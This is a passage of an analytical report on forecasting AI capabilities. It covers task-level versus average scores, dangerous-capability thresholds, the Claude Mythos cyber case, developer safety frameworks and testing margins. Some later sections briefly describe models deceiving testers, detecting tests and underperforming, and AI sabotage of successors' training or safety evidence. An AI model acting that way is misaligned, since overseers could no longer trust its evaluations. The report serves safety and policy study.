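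Krsteski and Meyer also show that a poor predictor can easily look good. A common measure is how often a predictor gives a successful attempt a higher chance of success than a failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A predictor that treats every task as equally difficult scores 0.72, only because it accounts for some agents being better than others.

### Do these results contradict the finding that most tasks scale irregularly?

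Lourie and colleagues found steady improvement on only 39% of tasks, while the best of these methods predict scores to within about 2 points on average. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Lourie and colleagues' collection included very short tests and tests that nearly every model failed. Bhagia and colleagues chose eight established multiple-choice tasks and dropped two others as too noisy, and Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks. None of these researchers chose tasks at random, so we can't infer from their studies what share of all tasks can be forecast.

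The models also differ in scale. The largest model behind the 39% figure took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, and the smallest runs that Krajewski and colleagues tried to predict used roughly the same amount. Even if scores on a task look flat or erratic below that level, larger models may be well past the task's minimum scale.

Training data also matters. Both successful methods used a fixed data mixture that included the skills being tested. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, scores rose more than 10 points above chance on only eight of their 12 benchmarks, and they fitted the formula only to those eight.

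Finally, the studies define success differently. Lourie and colleagues checked whether a curve had a regular shape, while the forecasters measured how far their predictions missed. Bhagia and colleagues missed ARC-Easy by 8 to 10 points even though its curve is regular. In their own setup, they came within 4 points on CommonsenseQA, where scores had risen and fallen in Gadre and colleagues' models. The share of forecasts that count as successful also depends on how much error is allowed.

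| Forecasts | Tasks | Within 2 points | Within 10% of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 8 | 3 | 6 |

By the stricter standard, the forecasts succeeded on between three-eighths and two-thirds of tasks that the researchers had chosen partly for being well behaved. That is compatible with a success rate of 39% on a less favourable collection of tasks. Gadre and colleagues' large errors on single tasks were partly due to their method, since HellaSwag, where their errors were largest, was one of the easier tasks to forecast with the new methods.

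Better methods do not work for the cases that first made single tasks look unpredictable. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 8%, and it is the only one below 175 billion parameters that would have passed Krajewski and colleagues' cut-off of 5 points above chance. Their formula has two constants, and one usable score cannot determine both.

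## Which claims about capability need a forecast for the particular task?

Even the best forecasting methods fail on tasks where small models score near zero, but many decisions do not depend on any single task. A forecast of the average score is enough to support a claim if the claim would stay equally true however the individual scores changed, as long as their average stayed the same. Otherwise, the forecaster needs to know something about the individual tasks.

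### What an average can support

Before paying for a larger training run, a developer may only want to know whether the larger model is likely to be better overall. That is a claim about the average score, so a forecast of the average can support it even with a fairly large error. For example, one of Gadre and colleagues' forecasts missed by 5 points, but the actual improvement was three times that size, so the forecast was still right that the larger model would be better.

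A forecast of the average can also rank planned models, often more reliably than it predicts their scores. Suppose plan A has a predicted average of 52% and plan B has 50%, and each prediction typically misses by 1.5 points. If the two errors are unrelated, A has about an 83% chance of scoring higher. But both predictions usually come from the same fitted curve, so they tend to be too high or too low together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, most of the error cancels when the plans are compared, and A's chance rises to about 98%.

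An index of many benchmarks can show how fast broad ability is rising, which may be what a government or an investor most wants to know. That rate applies only to the mix of tasks in the index.

An average close to 0% or 100% also limits the scores on single tasks. If 20 tasks average 97%, their scores fall short of 100% by a total of 60 points, so no task can score below 40%. If they average 2%, no task can score above 40%. But if they average 45%, any one of them could score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

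### A named ability will pass a threshold

Suppose the average over 20 tasks is 40%, and a forecaster correctly predicts that it will rise to 45%. The total gain of 100 points could come from every task gaining 5 points, or from one task jumping from 0% to 100% while the other 19 stay the same. Suppose that one task is writing programs that break into other software, and the developer has promised extra safeguards once a model succeeds at it half the time. The developer needs the safeguards if that task jumps to 100%, but not if every task gains 5 points, because the score on that task is then only 5%.

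Overall ability still gives some information about the task. If it implies a score of 45% and models typically deviate from the implied score by 15 points, the next model has about a 16% chance of exceeding 60%. A forecast for the task itself would be much more decisive if it typically missed by only 3 points. The chance of exceeding 60% would then be about 95% if the forecast were 65%, and almost zero if it were 45%. Current methods are that accurate on some tasks but miss by 10 points or more on others.

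### A dangerous ability will appear somewhere

Other claims cover a whole list of abilities. A developer might want to say that its next model will have none of 20 abilities that could cause great harm. Whether this claim is true depends on the highest score on the list, because one dangerous ability would make it false.

Suppose each of the 20 abilities has a 5% chance of appearing in the next model. On average, one will appear. If they appear independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they all depend on the same underlying skill and can only appear together, the chance is 5%. A forecaster therefore needs a forecast for each ability and needs to know how closely the abilities are linked.

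The highest score also depends on how many abilities the list covers. If scores scatter independently around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 20 scores is typically about 19 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 25 points above it. Adding tasks makes the average easier to predict, but also makes an unusually high score on at least one of them more likely. No list of tests includes an ability that nobody has thought of, so forecasts for known tasks cannot fully support a claim that nothing dangerous will appear.

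### A system will be able to do a whole job

Suppose a job has five necessary steps, an AI system's success rates on them average 80%, and success on one step does not affect the others. If the system succeeds 80% of the time on each step, it completes the job 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. If it always succeeds on four steps and always fails on the fifth, the average is still 80%, but it never completes the job. For a given average, the product of the rates is highest when they are equal, so 33% is the highest completion rate possible with an 80% average. To complete the job 80% of the time with equal rates, the system would have to succeed on each step nearly 96% of the time.

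Steps are rarely independent. If the same difficult cases cause every step to fail, the system could complete the whole job up to 80% of the time. An average of 80% across the steps is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 80% on the whole job.

Measurements of AI agents show that multiplying success rates on short tasks can underestimate or overestimate success on longer ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the best systems of 2025 succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, and 50% of the time on tasks that take just over two hours. The second group of tasks is about five times as long, so multiplying five 80% success rates together would have predicted 33%, which is too low. But systems that succeeded half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeeded less than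 a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks, for which a constant rate of failure would have predicted 33%.

A benchmark may also omit a step that the job requires. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it in a real project. A forecast of the coding score would not have predicted how much work was left. Forecasting whether AI will automate a job requires results on the whole job, or at least on every step that could prevent automation.

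### A system will not fail badly on any task

This claim depends on the lowest score. A system can average 95% across twenty tasks even if it always fails on one of them. Another study from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. A test with nine American questions for every Ethiopian one would give an average of 72%, and a reader couldn't tell from that average how badly the system would serve an Ethiopian user.

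Even an accurate forecast for every task would not be enough, because a score counts all mistakes equally, whether an agent misspells a file name or deletes a customer's records. Serious failures may also be too rare to show up in a test. If a system passes all 300 of 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. A developer making this claim needs evidence about rare cases, such as the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

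### A harmful tendency will shrink with scale

Capability scores measure what a model can do, but even a very capable model may tend to deceive or flatter its users. Larger models can also do worse on particular tasks while their average scores improve, which is called inverse scaling, so a rising average is no evidence that a bad tendency is weakening.

Many tendencies also depend on training after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a curve fitted to those scores could not have predicted the change.

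A forecast of the tendency alone can mislead too, because harm requires both the tendency and the ability to act on it. Suppose a model tries to deceive its testers in 10% of trials and succeeds in 20% of those attempts, so it deceives them in 2% of all trials. A larger model tries half as often, in 5% of trials, but succeeds in 60% of those attempts, so it deceives them in 3% of all trials.

Some researchers are trying to forecast tendencies directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, reports that certain patterns of activity inside a model predict whether fine-tuning will cause emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The review also reports that other signals, available before fine-tuning starts, predict how well the resulting model will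 follow its developers' intentions.

### Claude Mythos and two kinds of hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic described a leap in finding flaws in software and in exploiting them, both of which an attacker needs to do. Exploiting means working out how to use a known flaw to crash or take control of a program.

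Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two. To measure exploitation, it used an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

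The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because no public benchmark for this was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI therefore looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. It was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms.

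Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. A single forecast of "cyber ability" could not have distinguished this from a large improvement in both finding flaws and assessing them.

The distinction matters because an attack requires both abilities, so its success rate is the product of the two rates. Suppose an older model finds a usable flaw 80% of the time but can exploit only 10% of the flaws it finds. Then 8% of its attacks succeed. If a new model is no better at finding flaws but can exploit 70% of them, 56% of its attacks succeed. The average of the two scores has risen from 45% to 75%, while the success rate has risen sevenfold. A modest gain in an average can therefore accompany a large change in what an attacker can do,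 if the gain comes in the step where most attacks were failing.

Tests of complete attacks measure this more directly. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model completed it. The index excludes this result because the institute had not published the average number of steps the model completed.

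An attacker can usually try more than once and needs only one attempt to succeed, so the average success rate for single attempts understates the danger. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time.

Anyone who extended the trend from 2025 would have correctly expected models to get better at exploiting flaws, but would have been wrong about the timing by several months. They would have had no basis for predicting whether Mythos Preview would also be better at finding flaws. Epoch AI made its comparison after the model appeared, so the comparison measures how far the model departed from the trend and does not test a forecast published beforehand.

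### What developers and regulators ask for

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks as their models improve. Most of these plans take effect when a model gains a particular ability. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, for instance, has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. Another concerns models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, from design to use. Each threshold depends on a particular ability and involves a job with several necessary steps, so a forecast of average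 ability would not show when a model will reach either one.

For automated AI research, Anthropic offers two alternative criteria. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, which is again a claim about a whole job. The second requires that the company observe or expect progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the normal rate. If a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in scale, doubling the rate would equal the gain from an 81-fold increase in one year. An overall index is the right tool for measuring this acceleration, but the company also needs evidence from outside the index that automated research plausibly caused much of it.

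Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This seriously hinders forecasting, because there are no scores to fit a curve to until the test exists.

The company's earlier policies relied more on prediction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. To keep that commitment, Anthropic had to know when its models were getting close to the next level. It therefore planned a buffer, so that its tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale could take a model past a threshold.

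In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes to the policy that its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but expected that it might come to need quantitative predictions. By February 2026, even finished models were getting harder to judge. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but that decision required more subjective judgement than it would like.

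Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds that prompt a response plan when a model reaches them. The company's governance bodies review and approve that plan under version 2.0 of its framework, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). An alert threshold gives useful warning only if it is far enough below the level at which the model's ability becomes dangerous.

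The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for forecasts more explicitly. Companies that sign it commit to defining measurable levels of capability for each serious risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This amounts to a separate forecast for each risk, which an estimate of general progress could inform but not replace.

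The European Commission's code also covers abilities that nobody has predicted. It requires companies to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. This is a sensible response to the problem of the highest score, because a fixed list of tests would miss any ability not on it.

The section on timelines lets companies choose their method. METR (2025) has published a sample framework with a section for these estimates, but the harder part is producing the numbers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the companies that have signed the code, where participants discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view.

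Such a combination could hide the earliest date, which matters most. Suppose four companies expect their models to reach a dangerous level of some ability in 18 months and a fifth expects to reach it in 6. The average is 15.6 months, but if the fifth company is right, a model with the ability will exist in 6 months. Governments that want to prepare for its first appearance need the earliest credible date as well as the average.

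Scientific advice to governments has become more specific about these limits. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found no consensus on how to predict future progress. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrasts steady overall progress with unpredictable jumps in specific capabilities, as Ganguli and colleagues did. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

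The example given there is that models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. Unlike the jump in GPT-3's addition scores, this improvement came from a change in how people used the models, so even a perfect forecast of how scores rise with training compute would not have predicted it.

### When an overall index may be enough

There is a reasonable case for relying on general ability, because if dangerous abilities follow it closely, a rise in an overall index will be a warning of all of them, including those nobody has thought to test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos did not break the trend once one allows for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to make models larger. He thinks steady general progress took models past a point where their hacking ability became frightening.

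There was also some warning in the abilities of earlier models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models released during 2025 already had sophisticated hacking skills, and that Claude Opus 4.6 brought a notable improvement in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. A policymaker following general progress had good reason to prepare for a model like Mythos, even without knowing which month it would arrive.

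An overall index is more useful for timing safeguards when it is closely linked to the dangerous ability. Suppose the ability appears, on average, when models reach 160 on the index, but the level varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that puts safeguards in place at 152 will be in time in about 95% of cases. If the index rises by 1.5 points a month, the safeguards will be ready about five months earlier than necessary on average, which may be acceptable. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer would have to act at 144 to be equally safe, almost eleven months early on average.

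The evidence for a close link is limited. Mowshowitz was explaining a result that was already known, and the cyber index covers only one field. Epoch's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend also has a wide interval. A developer that prepared for a lead of seven months would have been late if the true figure were 13 months, but a lead of that size would not have mattered to anyone who had started preparing more than a year ahead.

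A forecast for the particular task may also be too uncertain to change a decision. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million, and lacking them when a dangerous ability appears would cost $20 million. The developer should install them if the chance of the ability appearing is above 5%. If the overall index suggests a 20% chance, and the best task forecast could only move that estimate to between 10% and 60%, the developer should install the safeguards whatever the forecast shows. The forecast would be worth making only if it could lower the estimate below 5%.

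This argument is strongest for safeguards that are easy to adopt and protect against severe harms. It is weaker when the safeguards have serious drawbacks, such as delaying a model that would have many good uses, because the developer then has much more to gain from knowing which ability will appear and when. The argument also applies only to abilities that tend to rise with general ability. Developers can't use an index to anticipate harmful tendencies, or an unexpected failure in an otherwise highly capable system.

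### Forecasting, testing and safety margins

Testing a finished model requires no extrapolation, and for a specific ability it is usually more reliable than any forecast, but the answer comes late. In August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on results from the previous few days and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the most serious category in its framework. A company in that position can still restrict the release, but it has little time to build protections it has not already planned.

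OpenAI had anticipated this problem in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Until then, the company had been confident that its models were safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to cause severe harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It expected stronger models to require reliable safeguards, and therefore more planning and coordination.

Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, says that OpenAI treats a model's performance in any one round of testing as a lower bound, since better prompts or tools may bring out more. The tested version may also differ from the released one. Some early evaluations of Mythos Preview used an internal version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that the version partner organisations received was much stronger.

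Running only a few trials adds to the uncertainty. If a model fails a simulated attack in all of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Failure on a test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to elicit it and the model had no incentive to underperform.

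A safety margin allows for some of these errors by having the developer act while a model's score is still well below the dangerous level. Under the European Commission's code, the margin must account for possible improvements after the test, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and how accurate similar past assessments have been. The last requirement gives companies a reason to record their forecasts and check them later, since otherwise they cannot know how large their errors usually are.

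But choosing the size of the margin also requires a forecast. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 50%, and the next model is likely to gain 10 points on Epoch's overall index. If the score rises with the index as gradually as it does on WeirdML, the current model can score up to 31% without the next one passing 50%, so the margin has to be 19 points. If it rises as steeply as on ARC-AGI, the current model must score below 11%, so the margin has to be 39 points. A developer that doesn't know how steep the curve is must use the larger margin and will sometimes hold back a model unnecessarily.

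A margin also gives no protection against an ability that appears suddenly, such as when one model scores 0% on a test and the next scores 60%. More frequent testing can help. In its code, the European Commission asks companies to run lighter evaluations at set points during development, such as whenever training compute reaches a certain amount. Testing saved copies of a model during training can catch a rise early if the ability develops over a long enough stretch of training and does not depend on the later stages.

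Forecasts are most valuable when harm could occur before testing is finished, or when safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train. Before a model's release, someone could steal its parameters, and its developers may use it extensively for their own research. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by AI systems will be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Testing a model just before its public release would be too late to prevent such harm.
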